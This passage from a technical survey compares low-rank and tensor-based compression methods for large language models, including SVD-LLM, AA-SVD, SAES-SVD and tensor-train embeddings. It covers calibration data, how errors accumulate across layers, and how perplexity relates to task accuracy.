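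Qi and colleagues report a much larger gap between Swift-SVD and SVD-LLM on Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model. With 40% removed and equal cuts everywhere, Swift-SVD averages 43% on six tests and SVD-LLM 34%. They note that SVD-LLM often fails on calibration samples of uneven length, but its 43% on WinoGrande, a two-option test, is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the run or the scoring. Their LLaMA-7B baselines have the same problem. With 20% removed, they list FWSVD at 5% on WinoGrande, far below guessing, where Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured 50%.

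One of their results resembles the gains from LASER. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters averaged 42% before compression and 59% after Swift-SVD removed a fifth of it. Qi and colleagues suggest that compression had a mild regularising effect. A fault in the baseline seems more likely, because the uncompressed model scored 25% on ARC-Easy, about what guessing would give on its mostly four-option school science questions, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 83%.

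### Which inputs count

Activation-aware SVD minimises output error on the calibration text. The two papers that tested the choice of text on LLaMA-7B, with the same objective and 20% removed, disagree about how much it matters. Wang, Zheng and colleagues replaced WikiText-2 with C4, found that perplexity on WikiText-2 rose only from 7.9 to 8.6, and concluded that SVD-LLM is not very sensitive to the choice. Qi and colleagues made the same replacement and saw a rise from 7.9 to 11.3. With 40% removed, they saw a rise from 13.4 to 37.0, and using eight times as much C4 text only lowered it to 35.0. Both papers used 256 samples, and neither paper's description explains the difference in their results.

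Differences in calibration data also complicate comparisons between the methods. With 20% removed, Swift-SVD's perplexity on C4 is 11.4, against 15.8 for SVD-LLM, but Qi and colleagues calibrated Swift-SVD on C4 for that result, whereas Wang, Zheng and colleagues calibrated SVD-LLM on WikiText-2.

The effect is clearest across languages. Lu and colleagues calibrated LLaMA-7B on English Wikipedia text, removed 30% of the parameters, and measured the cosine similarity between the activations on each test text and those on the calibration text. Their method, NSVD, uses most of the rank to minimise output error and the rest to approximate what remains of the weights, regardless of the inputs.

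| Test text | Similarity to calibration text | Original | All rank on output error | 5% of rank on weight error | 20% of rank on weight error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiText-2 | 0.94 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| C4 | 0.75 | 7.3 | 25.8 | 24.4 | 24.1 |
| Chinese | 0.46 | 5.8 | 688 | 578 | 250 |
| Japanese | 0.45 | 5.4 | 813 | 368 | 205 |

Using a fifth of the rank to minimise weight error instead of output error raises perplexity by 6% on the calibration domain, but cuts it by 64% in Chinese and 75% in Japanese. The compressed model is still useless in both languages. The damage from compression also depends on the model. Mistral-7B with 30% removed had a perplexity of 19 in Chinese and 15 in Japanese even without NSVD. Lu and colleagues report only perplexity, so we can't tell from their results whether the method improves task performance.

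Qi and colleagues did measure task accuracy. They compressed models with Swift-SVD using three kinds of calibration text: C4, a mixture of the validation sets of seven multiple-choice tests, and the validation set of only the test being scored. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. MathQA consists of mathematics word problems with five answer options.

| Share removed | Calibration text | Average of seven tests | MathQA |
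| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | – | 60% | 50% |
| 20% | C4 | 52% | 32% |
| 20% | Mixture | 54% | 45% |
| 20% | Same test | 55% | 48% |
| 40% | C4 | 43% | 23% |
| 40% | Mixture | 49% | 39% |
| 40% | Same test | 50% | 43% |

Only the calibration text, which defines the output error, changes between these runs. The method, model and rank stay the same. On MathQA with 40% removed, changing the text raises accuracy from just above guessing to most of the original score. Web text evidently activates few of the directions that the model uses for mathematics, so truncation discards them. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because the calibration text may have included the evaluation questions. Evaluators normally score several of these tests on their validation sets, since the test answers are not public.

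### Adding weight error back

The calibration problem gives weight error a use. Because it treats all input directions as equally likely, it protects directions that the sample text happened to miss. COALA can add it to the objective, which becomes

‖WX − ŴX‖² + μ‖W − Ŵ‖².

This is the same as adding μ to the variance of every input. In the worked example, the squared error becomes 1 + μ if we keep the 3 and 0.09 + 9μ if we keep the 1. Keeping the 1 is better until μ reaches about 0.11. Above that, keeping the 3 is better, as in plain SVD.

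Parkina and Rakhuba tested the extra term on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, apparently with 10% of the parameters removed. They took the calibration text from the same commonsense data they used for the tests, and averaged the accuracies over seven tests.

| Method | Error minimised | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | – | 57.1% |
| ASVD | Output error, approximately | 38.9% |
| SVD-LLM | Output error | 42.7% |
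| COALA, μ = 0 | Output error, with stable arithmetic | 43.3% |
| COALA | Output error plus weight error | 45.1% |

Adding the weight-error term can only increase the output error on the calibration text, but it raised accuracy on all seven tests. In the best settings across several models, that term, measured at the solution found without it, was one to ten times as large as the output-error term.

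The gains did not extend to MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. With 20% of Mistral-7B removed, COALA beat SVD-LLM on all seven commonsense tests, including by 10 points on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, but scored 41.2% on MMLU against SVD-LLM's 41.8%. The uncompressed model scored 62.5%. With 30% removed, COALA scored 27.4% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, but still scored 64% on ARC-Easy. A compressed model can therefore do reasonably well on the tests these papers mostly use after losing almost all of the knowledge that MMLU measures.

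### Lower perplexity without higher accuracy

*SigmaScale* (Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues, 2026) learns the scaling by gradient descent. It multiplies W by one diagonal matrix on the input side and another on the output side, truncates, undoes both scalings, and adjusts the two matrices to reduce the output error. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this cut the error during training by 21% to 44% on average, depending on the type of matrix. However, the whitening derivation shows that no scaling can give a lower output error than SVD-LLM at the same rank on the same text. If SigmaScale does better on tasks, the reason must be something other than lower output error under those conditions.

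They compared it with SVD-LLM and ASVD+, a variant of ASVD, and fine-tuned all the compressed models on instructions. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and averaged accuracy over five multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 35%.

| Share removed | Method | Llama 3.1 8B perplexity | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B perplexity | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | Original | 7.2 | 72.4% | 9.7 | 69.5% |
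| 10% | SVD-LLM | 13.3 | 62.4% | 11.5 | 66.3% |
| 10% | ASVD+ | 8.3 | 68.8% | 10.1 | 63.1% |
| 10% | SigmaScale | 9.0 | 70.1% | 10.9 | 66.5% |
| 25% | SVD-LLM | 18.2 | 55.6% | 13.6 | 62.9% |
| 25% | ASVD+ | 13.7 | 54.9% | 12.3 | 58.2% |
| 25% | SigmaScale | 18.5 | 59.7% | 14.7 | 61.5% |
| 50% | SVD-LLM | 39.8 | 44.4% | 21.8 | 53.8% |
| 50% | ASVD+ | 48.4 | 41.5% | 24.3 | 44.6% |
| 50% | SigmaScale | 138.6 | 42.8% | 31.9 | 49.7% |

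With 10% or 25% removed, ASVD+ has the lowest perplexity on both models but never the highest accuracy, and in three of the four cases it has the lowest accuracy. Choosing a method by perplexity would therefore pick the wrong one in these cases. At 50%, SVD-LLM has both the best perplexity and the best accuracy. One likely reason for the mismatch is that ASVD chooses its ranks by their effect on perplexity, using calibration text from the same Wikipedia collection, so it is partly optimised for the measure used to evaluate it. SigmaScale uses the same rank search, which may explain some of its lead over SVD-LLM on Llama.

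Methods with the same objective and nearly the same perplexity can differ in accuracy. In *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM*, Solgi, Madinei and colleagues (2025) minimised output error in Llama 2 13B by alternating between the two factors. With 20% of the model removed, this method had a perplexity of 6.19 and an average accuracy of 53.0% over five tasks, compared with 6.17 and 58.8% for SVD-LLM. On the 7B model the two methods were within half a point of each other, so the gap on the 13B model may be an error in one run. When Solgi and colleagues also changed how they distributed the ranks across layers, perplexity and accuracy both improved on both models.

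All of these scores come from choosing among given answers or predicting a single word. Lavrinovics and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test longer generated text or code.

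## Errors that accumulate across layers

Activation-aware SVD minimises the output error of one matrix at a time, but a model runs its compressed matrices one after another, so their errors can accumulate. In *SAES-SVD*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compressed a Llama model with SVD-LLM and compared its outputs with the original model's at every layer. The cosine similarity fell steadily across the layers, from 0.97 to 0.79.

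### How small errors grow

Let h be the residual stream that enters a layer in the original model, and ĥ the stream that enters the same layer in the compressed model. The error so far is e = ‖ĥ − h‖. The original layer computes a function f and adds the result to the stream, giving h + f(h). The compressed layer computes f̂ instead, giving ĥ + f̂(ĥ). The difference between the two results is the sum of three terms:

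- ĥ − h, the error from earlier layers, which the residual stream carries forward unchanged
- f(ĥ) − f(h), the original layer's response to a wrong input
- f̂(ĥ) − f(ĥ), the local error, which comes from compressing this layer

If the original layer stretches the distance between two inputs by at most a factor L, its response to the wrong input differs by at most Le. Writing ε for the size of the local error, the error after the layer is at most

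(1 + L)e + ε.

The error starts at zero, so after n layers with the same L and ε it is at most

ε + (1 + L)ε + … + (1 + L)ⁿ⁻¹ε = ε((1 + L)ⁿ − 1)/L.

With L = 0.1, a local error of 0.01 and 32 layers, the bound is about 2.0. If the errors merely added up, the total would be 0.32. The first 16 layers account for 82% of the bound because their errors pass through more layers. An error in the first layer passes through 31 more and can grow 19-fold.

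The error reaches this worst-case bound only if every layer stretches it as much as possible and all the local errors point in the same direction. Without any stretching, 32 local errors in unrelated directions would combine to only about 0.06. A layer can also cancel part of the error that reaches it, and several of the methods below are designed to encourage this.

The ε in this bound is the layer's error on ĥ, the input it receives in the compressed model. A method that minimises output error on the original model's activations controls the error on h instead, and the two errors can differ more and more with depth.

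### Evidence from pruning

Two pruning studies measured the accumulated error directly. Pruning sets individual weights to zero instead of lowering the rank, so the effects may differ in size for factorisation, but the recursion applies to both.

Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, removed two of every four weights in Llama 3 8B and then adjusted the rest to reproduce the original activations. They fitted either one matrix at a time or a larger part of the model together. The matrix-local error, which compares each adjusted matrix with the original on the same inputs, was similar either way. But when the compressed models ran normally, fitting one matrix at a time led to a much larger accumulated error and a perplexity of 19.2, compared with 10.7 when they fitted each attention layer and each feed-forward layer as a unit.

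Another experiment used groups that deliberately mixed attention and feed-forward matrices, with a non-linear function inside each group. Perplexity was 12.1, so most of the benefit comes from letting several matrices compensate for each other through a non-linear function, and little comes from the particular grouping.

The next table shows how this affected accuracy, averaged over seven multiple-choice tests. A block here is an attention layer and the feed-forward layer that follows it.

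| Model | Perplexity, fitted by matrix | Perplexity, fitted by block | Accuracy, by matrix | Accuracy, by block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-6.7B | 14.3 | 12.7 | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.0 | 4.6 | 63.1% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.6 | 12.9 | 64.5% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.9 | 6.5 | 67.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.0 | 5.9 | 70.0% | 69.9% |

How much perplexity improves barely predicts how much accuracy improves. In Qwen2.5-14B, perplexity fell by 78% and accuracy rose by 1.2 points, while in OPT-6.7B perplexity fell by 11% and accuracy rose by 2 points.

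*Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) reduced the accumulated error in three steps. It fitted whole blocks instead of single matrices, then gave each block the original model's activations as input, and finally fitted overlapping pairs of blocks. The table gives its results after removing half the weights with SparseGPT, a pruning method that already refits each matrix. It shows the error at the last block on the calibration data, the mean perplexity over three texts, and the mean accuracy over seven tests.

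| Model | What they fitted | Error | Perplexity | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125M | Original model | – | 31.1 | 37.8% |
| | Single matrices | 0.019 | 41.5 | 38.0% |
| | Overlapping pairs of blocks | 0.004 | 35.0 | 37.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | Original model | – | 7.7 | 60.0% |
| | Single matrices | 2.86 | 9.7 | 55.5% |
| | Blocks | 1.24 | 9.1 | 54.8% |
| | Blocks, with original inputs | 0.48 | 8.9 | 54.9% |
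| | Overlapping pairs of blocks | 0.37 | 9.0 | 55.1% |

The OPT-125M accuracies are weak evidence of the error's effect, because the original model scores only two points above the roughly 36% expected from guessing and so has little accuracy to lose. LLaMA-7B is a better test, and there the error fell by 87% without any gain in accuracy. Accuracy did improve when the starting point was much worse. With magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights and refits nothing, the first two steps reduced the error from 8.08 (fitting single matrices) to 0.63 and raised accuracy from 46.9% to 54.7%.

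Fitting overlapping pairs of blocks also overfitted the calibration data. In LLaMA-7B it cut the error on the calibration text from 0.48 to 0.37 but raised the error on Wikipedia text from 2.30 to 2.53. The same happened with the two other pruning methods. Even before that step, the error on new text was almost five times the error on the calibration text. In OPT-125M both errors fell, and the researchers suggest that a larger model can more easily overfit a small sample, which here was 256 passages of 1,024 tokens. Adding passages generated by the original model lowered both the error on new text and the perplexity.

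### Correcting errors from earlier layers

Sinha and Fleuret (2026), in *AA-SVD*, distinguish four errors that a factorisation can minimise. Let X be a matrix's inputs in the original model and X′ its inputs once the earlier layers are compressed:

- ‖W − Ŵ‖ is the weight error.
- ‖WX − ŴX‖ is the output error on the original inputs, which they say SVD-LLM and ASVD minimise.
- ‖WX′ − ŴX′‖ is the output error on the shifted inputs, which they attribute to Dobi-SVD.
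- ‖WX − ŴX′‖ compares the original output with what the compressed matrix makes of the shifted inputs.

Of these objectives, only ‖WX − ŴX′‖ fits a layer to correct errors from earlier layers. Here X is the layer's original input and X′ is its input in the compressed model. Suppose W is 3, X is 2, and compression upstream has shrunk the input to X′ = 1. The original output was 6. The two errors that use the same input on both sides, ‖WX − ŴX‖ and ‖WX′ − ŴX′‖, are zero if Ŵ stays at 3, but the compressed model then outputs 3. Minimising ‖WX − ŴX′‖ sets Ŵ to 6, which restores the original output. Real shifts are harder to correct because compression may have removed information that no later matrix can recover.

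This problem also has an exact solution. Ordinary linear regression first finds the matrix that maps X′ to WX with the least error. The second step whitens that matrix with the covariance of X′, instead of that of X, and then truncates it.

After factorising all the matrices in a block, Sinha and Fleuret refine them together. They use gradient descent, with 25 passes over 256 calibration passages, to bring the block's output on the shifted inputs close to the original block's output on the original inputs. This step is a short retraining on the calibration text, although they describe the method as needing no retraining. They tested every combination on LLaMA-7B. Each cell of the table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, then average accuracy over seven tests on which guessing would score about 31%.

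| Error minimised | 20% removed | 20%, refined | 40% removed | 40%, refined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight error | 20,000 / 31% | 7.4 / 50% | 500,000 / 30% | 10.9 / 45% |
| Output error, original inputs | 7.9 / 45% | 6.9 / 50% | 13.1 / 37% | 8.4 / 44% |
| Output error, shifted inputs | 8.2 / 45% | 7.3 / 45% | 14.9 / 36% | 8.5 / 44% |
| Original output from shifted inputs | 7.7 / 46% | 7.1 / 48% | 12.2 / 38% | 8.5 / 43% |

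Without refinement, fitting each matrix to correct earlier errors gains only about one point of accuracy over SVD-LLM's objective, whereas refinement gains up to 19 points. With 40% removed, the model initialised with plain SVD started at chance accuracy but had the highest accuracy of all after refinement, even though its perplexity was 30% above the best. The final version of AA-SVD therefore starts by minimising the ordinary output error and relies on refinement to correct errors from earlier layers.

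In the same paper, perplexity hardly improved beyond about 64 calibration passages, but accuracy with 20% removed was still rising steeply between 64 and 128. Tuning the method by perplexity could therefore lead to using too few passages.

SAES-SVD, by Hu and colleagues, gets its correction from a single SVD per matrix, with no gradient descent. Its target lies between the output that the original matrix would give on the shifted inputs and the output it gave in the original model:

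W(X′ + β(X − X′)), with β between 0 and 1.

The method tries to avoid adding new error, and β sets how much of the old error it also tries to undo, from none at β = 0 to all of it at β = 1. It chooses β separately for each matrix to maximise the kept singular values' share of the total sum of squares. The chosen β tends to rise with depth, which fits the recursion, since later layers have more error to correct.

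In Llama 2 7B with 20% removed, a fixed correction raised average accuracy over four tests from 58.7% to 62.0%. Choosing β for each matrix raised it to 63.0%, but only when the range of β was limited. Allowing any value from 0 to 1 gave 58.5%, slightly worse than no correction, although perplexity was slightly better, so the target that is easiest to compress is evidently not always the one that gives the best accuracy.

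### Choosing where to cut

If equal errors do unequal damage, a method should not remove the same share of every matrix. How much it removes from each one can have a large effect on accuracy. When Hu and colleagues combined SAES-SVD with the ranks that ASVD's search chose, accuracy on LLaMA-7B with 40% removed rose from 41% to 47%.

SVD-LLM V2, by Wang, Alam and colleagues, groups matrices by type, such as attention or feed-forward, and redistributes rank within each group according to the output error that truncation causes. The code was not public, so Sinha and Fleuret reimplemented the method from its description and found no discernible gain over SVD-LLM.

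Dobi-SVD (2025) instead learns the ranks by gradient descent. In *Zero Sum SVD*, Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026) timed it at over 19 hours on LLaMA-7B, against 8 minutes for SVD-LLM. With 20% removed, Dobi-SVD has a worse perplexity on WikiText-2 than SVD-LLM (8.5 against 7.9) but a higher accuracy (46% against 44%).

*LACE-SVD* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compresses one layer at a time at several candidate ratios, records how much the loss on calibration text rises, and restores the layer. It then uses dynamic programming to choose a ratio for each layer, minimising the sum of these rises within the parameter budget. In LLaMA-7B this preserves the first seven and last five layers and compresses the middle layers most. The recursion explains why early layers need protection. The last layers may need it because no later layers can correct their errors before the prediction.

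Liu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring layers separately ignores how their errors interact. They partly compensate with a second stage, which refits each output-side factor and then corrects the matrices that write to the residual stream. This stage keeps a correction only if it moves the layer's output closer to the original. With 60% removed from LLaMA-7B, allocation alone lowered perplexity from 53.7 to 45.2, and the whole method lowered it to 32.6. Accuracy rose only from 31% to 33%, barely above guessing.

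Abbasi and colleagues' method, ZS-SVD, uses gradients to score every singular value after whitening. If the loss changes at a rate g as a singular value σ grows, deleting σ should change the loss by about −σg, so a positive g means the deletion should reduce the loss. ZS-SVD deletes components one at a time across the whole model, choosing each time among the smallest remaining singular values of each matrix. If the predicted changes so far add up to more than zero, it deletes the component whose negative prediction is closest to zero. Otherwise, it deletes the one whose positive prediction is closest to zero.

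Gradient scores are useful for choosing which components to delete, but they cannot forecast the damage. With 40% removed from LLaMA-7B, choosing deletions so that the predicted total change in loss stayed near zero gave a perplexity of 11.4, and ignoring the sign of the predictions gave 12.0. Starting with the components that the gradient rated most harmful to the model gave 369,350. Even under the first rule, perplexity rose from 5.7 to 11.4, which means that the average loss per token rose by 0.7. The gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the loss after thousands of deletions.

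Safari and Hutter (2026), in *SVD-Surgeon*, start from the opposite assumption. In a fully trained model, they argue, the gradient is close to zero, so the second-order term determines how the loss changes. They estimate this term from how the gradients for different singular values vary together across calibration samples, which gives a matrix H for each layer. If the method deletes the values σ_C and keeps the others, the best adjustment to the kept values is

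H_SS⁻¹ H_SC σ_C,

where H_SS is the part of H for the kept values and H_SC the part that links kept and deleted ones. Suppose that there are two singular values, both diagonal entries of H are 1, and the entry linking them is 0.5. Deleting a singular value of 1 should raise the loss by 0.5. Increasing the other one by 0.5 cuts the rise to 0.375.

The adjustment lowered SVD-LLM's perplexity on OPT-6.7B only from 12.05 to 12.00 with 20% removed, but from 53.2 to 23.8 with 60% removed. Also using H to choose which values to delete lowered the latter only to 23.4. Safari and Hutter evaluate the method by perplexity, so its effect on task accuracy is unknown. Abbasi and colleagues tested a simpler second-order score, which ignores the links between singular values, in ZS-SVD and found it slightly worse than the gradient.

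Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, build the accumulation of errors into the allocation itself. They object that earlier methods either equalise errors across layers, which does not minimise the total, or ignore how errors propagate. Their estimated cost of cutting a matrix to a given rank is the product of three factors:

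1. The share of the squared singular values that the cut removes, after whitening. One SVD gives this for every rank.
2. A scale for that matrix. They compress it alone to one reference size, measure the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, and divide by the share removed at that size.
3. A correction that depends on the layer's depth, to account for propagation.

If the reference cut removes 40% of the squared singular values and causes a divergence of 0.2, the scale is 0.5. A cut that removes 10% then has an estimated divergence of 0.05 before the depth correction. An integer programme finds the combination of ranks with the lowest total estimated divergence.

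They also change the decomposition to give more weight to errors in output directions the loss is sensitive to, which lowered perplexity by 19% on average. The allocation then raised accuracy by 2.1 to 4.7 points over the best earlier allocation methods on models from the Mistral, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. On a model with 70 billion parameters, it scored 4.0 points higher than equal cuts.

### What the corrections gained

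Most of these papers test LLaMA-7B with WikiText-2 as calibration data, so their results are roughly comparable. Each cell again gives perplexity on WikiText-2, then average accuracy over the same seven tests. The table leaves out versions that also quantise the factors.

| Method | 20% removed | 40% removed | 60% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVD-LLM | 7.9 / 44% | 13.1 / 37% | 53.7 / 31% |
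| Dobi-SVD | 8.5 / 46% | 13.5 / 38% | 46.2 / 32% |
| LACE-SVD | 7.4 / 47% | 12.0 / 40% | 32.6 / 33% |
| SAES-SVD | 7.2 / 49% | 10.4 / 41% | 22.0 / 33% |
| ZS-SVD | 6.7 / 50% | 11.4 / 41% | 45.2 / 32% |
| ZS-SVD with five gradient corrections | 6.4 / 51% | 9.5 / 42% | 20.4 / 34% |
| AA-SVD | 6.9 / 50% | 8.4 / 44% | 13.7 / 37% |

Papers report different scores for the original model. Hu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues list 52%, while Sinha and Fleuret, and Abbasi and colleagues, list 55%. The higher figure is probably right, because the lower average includes 67% on ARC-Easy, where *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* reports an independent measurement of 75%. Hu and colleagues report that SAES-SVD loses 2 points with 20% removed, but against the higher baseline it loses about 6.

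Perplexity predicts accuracy well in this table. Within each column, only SVD-LLM and Dobi-SVD are out of order, with 20% and 40% of parameters removed. Across columns, the three compressed models with a perplexity between 13 and 14 all score 37% or 38%, although different methods compressed them by different amounts. But all the entries use one model, one calibration text and one set of tests, and perplexity is measured on text from the same collection as the calibration text. Perplexity on C4 would give a different order. With 20% removed, Dobi-SVD has the lowest C4 perplexity in the table (10.0) and the second-lowest accuracy.

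Hu and colleagues also tested generated answers in programming (HumanEval) and mathematics (GSM8K), with 20% of the parameters removed.

| Model | Method | Seven multiple-choice tests | HumanEval | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 61% | 35% | 15% |
| | ASVD | 49% | 15% | 6% |
| | SVD-LLM | 57% | 27% | 10% |
| | SAES-SVD | 59% | 33% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 60% | 66% | 71% |
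| | ASVD | 50% | 41% | 42% |
| | SVD-LLM | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| | SAES-SVD | 58% | 63% | 69% |

The methods rank in the same order on all three kinds of test, so the gains from correcting accumulated errors seem to carry over to generated answers. The multiple-choice scores understate the damage, partly because guessing scores about 31%. On Qwen2.5-7B, ASVD lowered the multiple-choice score by 10 points and the GSM8K score by 29.

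Two of the figures need checking before anyone relies on this result. Hu and colleagues list 15% on GSM8K for the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B, but Chen and colleagues measured 45% to 58%, depending on the number of worked examples. Elsewhere in Hu and colleagues' paper, SVD-LLM scores 44% on seven multiple-choice tests with Llama 3 8B at the same compression, 13 points below its score in this result on a closely related model.

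## Tucker and tensor-train formats in embeddings, attention and feed-forward layers

The SVD methods in the last two sections give every weight matrix its own pair of factors. If several matrices use the same directions of the residual stream, the model stores those directions several times. The Tucker format can store them once by stacking related matrices, as TRAWL does. Tensor-train methods usually fold a single matrix into an array with many indices, to capture patterns that do not show up as low rank in the original matrix.

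### How the two formats work

An unfolding turns a tensor into a matrix by using some of its indices to label the rows and the rest to label the columns. For example, a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor unfolds into a 2 × 4 matrix in three ways, depending on which index labels the rows. Like the rearrangement used for Kronecker products, unfolding leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged, and truncated SVD works on the result as on any matrix.

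The Tucker format approximates a tensor with three indices by

X(i, j, l) ≈ Σ G(a, b, c) U(i, a) V(j, b) Z(l, c),

with the sum over a, b and c. U, V and Z are the factor matrices, one for each index, and G is the core, a smaller tensor that combines them. For an I × J × L tensor and an R₁ × R₂ × R₃ core, the format stores R₁R₂R₃ + IR₁ + JR₂ + LR₃ numbers. The usual algorithm, higher-order orthogonal iteration, consists of repeated SVDs:

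1. For each index, unfold X with that index in the rows and take the leading left singular vectors as the columns of its factor matrix.
2. Pick one index, multiply X by the transposed factor matrices of all the others, unfold the smaller result along the chosen index, and replace its factor matrix with the new leading left singular vectors.
3. Do the same for every index in turn, and repeat until the factors settle.
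4. Multiply X by all the transposed factor matrices to get the core.

The factor matrices have orthonormal columns, so the squared weight error equals the squared norm of X minus the squared norm of the core.

A tensor train for a matrix W splits the row number i into digits i₁, i₂, …, i_N and the column number j into digits j₁, j₂, …, j_N. It then approximates each entry by a product of small matrices:

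W(i, j) ≈ A₁(i₁, j₁) A₂(i₂, j₂) … A_N(i_N, j_N).

The small matrices for one position together form a core, and their widths are the ranks. A₁ has one row and A_N has one column, so the product is a single number. With two cores, the train is the same thing as a sum of Kronecker products, with as many terms as the rank. Javanmard, Pandit and Mardani (2026), in *Compressing Transformer Language Models via Matrix Product Operator Decomposition*, use the format's name from quantum physics and build it with the standard TT-SVD algorithm:

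1. Unfold W so that the first pair of digits labels the rows and all the other digits label the columns.
2. Take the truncated SVD. The left singular vectors, reshaped, are the first core.
3. Multiply the singular values into the right singular vectors, and reshape the result so that the rank and the next pair of digits label the rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. After N − 1 SVDs, what remains is the last core.

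For a vector, the tensor-train format splits only the row index into digits. For example, (1, 2, 2, 4, 3, 6, 6, 12) folds into a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor whose first unfolding has the rows (1, 2, 2, 4) and (3, 6, 6, 12). The second row is three times the first, so the unfolding has only one nonzero singular value. The remaining factor, (1, 2, 2, 4), folds into the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), which are also multiples of each other. Each of the eight numbers is therefore a product of one entry from each of (1, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 2), so six numbers reproduce the vector exactly.

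When the SVDs drop singular values, the squared weight error is at most the sum of the squares of all the dropped values. Each SVD is optimal for its own cut but not for the whole train, so the error can exceed the smallest possible error for the same ranks, by a factor of at most √(N − 1).

A tensor train with ranks capped at 64 can approximate a 4,096 × 4,096 projection with 107,040 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 157 times fewer. Since 4,096 is 2¹², the matrix folds into 12 cores, each with two row values and two column values. The ranks between the cores are 4, 16, then 64 seven times, then 16 and 4. The three cores at each end together hold 16 + 256 + 4,096 = 4,368 numbers, and each of the six in the middle holds 64 × 4 × 64 = 16,384.

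This count depends only on the shapes and ranks, so it is the same for a trained matrix and for random noise. The error depends on the singular values of the unfoldings. Cutting the train in the middle gives a 4,096 × 4,096 unfolding, and the train keeps 64 of its singular values. If all 4,096 were equal, the weight error would be at least 99.2% of the norm. The error can be small only if the largest 64 (1.6%) hold nearly all of the norm, and the other cuts add further conditions.

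### Embeddings: one train per token

The embedding table still holds a large share of the parameters in models small enough for phones. Xu, Xu and Mandic (2025) found in *TensorSLM* that its share exceeds 20% in about half of the small open models they examined. They compress each token's vector into its own tensor train, without training data. For instance, a vector of 27 numbers folds into a 3 × 3 × 3 tensor, and the three cores of a tensor train with ranks of one contain nine numbers in total.

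Since tokens share no cores, a device can add a word to its vocabulary by compressing a single vector. However, the method cannot use similarities between tokens, only patterns within one vector. There is little reason to expect patterns within a vector, because training does not favour any particular order of the coordinates.

Xu and colleagues could not try every combination of shapes and ranks, but they found that language modelling deteriorated markedly once they compressed the embeddings by more than 2.0 times, whatever the model and the number of cores. Their formula for the ratio subtracts one from the usual definition, so 2.0 could mean removing two-thirds of the table rather than half. Either way, the savings across the whole model are modest, because the versions they consider nearly undamaged have only 15% fewer parameters than the original for GPT-2, 8% for GPT-2 Medium and 5%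 for GPT-2 Large.

"Nearly undamaged" here means a perplexity of at most 100. Ben Ayad and colleagues measured 29 for the uncompressed GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, so a compressed model's perplexity could more than triple and still be within that limit.

The task results look better than the perplexity results. On film-review sentiment, the compressed versions of the larger Cerebras-GPT models tended to have higher precision and F1 than the originals. However, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models for this task, and fine-tuning also hid most of the damage to BERT's token table. On four commonsense tests without fine-tuning, tensor trains were more likely than truncated SVD to reach a higher average score. They also had lower perplexity than the Tucker format with the same folding.

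### The case for sharing directions

Each head in an attention layer has its own slice of each of the four projection matrices. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads per layer, and each slice is 4,096 × 128. Stacking the slices by projection type and by head, with the output projection transposed, gives a 4,096 × 128 × 4 × 32 tensor.

The argument for compressing this tensor as a whole is that every head in a layer receives the same inputs, so the heads' weights may occupy the same directions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LeSTD*, make this case, and one of their settings for GPT-J shows how much sharing could save. GPT-J has 16 heads, each 256 numbers wide, and 67.1 million attention weights per layer. The setting keeps 2,048 of the 4,096 residual-stream directions and everything along the other indices:

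- core: 2,048 × 256 × 4 × 16 = 33.6 million
- residual-stream factor: 4,096 × 2,048 = 8.4 million
- the two other factors: 0.07 million

The total is 42.0 million, or 63% of the original. Four separate truncated SVDs of the same total size could keep only 1,282 directions each. If the projections use the same directions, sharing keeps 60% more directions.

To test this, Li and colleagues took the leading directions of one, two or three heads in layer 15 of Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B, and measured how much of other heads' squared norm lay along them. The share was consistently higher for heads in the same layer than for a head in layer 25. This gap is the test's only evidence of sharing, and it comes from a few heads. The share also rose with the number of directions and source heads, but even random directions capture more as their number grows. With one source head, the share captured from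 other heads levelled off well below the share captured from the source head itself.

The same reasoning applies to layers, since they all read from and write to one residual stream. Basis Sharing (2024) stores common singular vectors for groups of layers and reports better perplexity and accuracy than with a separate SVD for each layer. But the weaker overlap with layer 25 suggests that layers have less common structure to exploit than heads do.

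### TensorLLM and LeSTD

TensorLLM (2025) applies the Tucker format to the stacked heads of an attention layer, without calibration data. According to Li and colleagues, the TensorLLM paper reports accuracy gains along with up to 250-fold compression of the attention weights, at rates that vary by layer and dataset. But one attention layer holds only 1.1% of GPT-J's parameters, so compressing it 250-fold would shrink the whole model by just under 1.1%.

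The accuracy gains disappeared when attention weights were compressed throughout the model. Li and colleagues tested TensorLLM at four sizes on three tasks, using GPT-J, Llama 2 13B and OPT-30B, and it scored below the uncompressed model in all 36 cases. LASER's gains also largely disappeared when later researchers applied rank reduction across a whole model.

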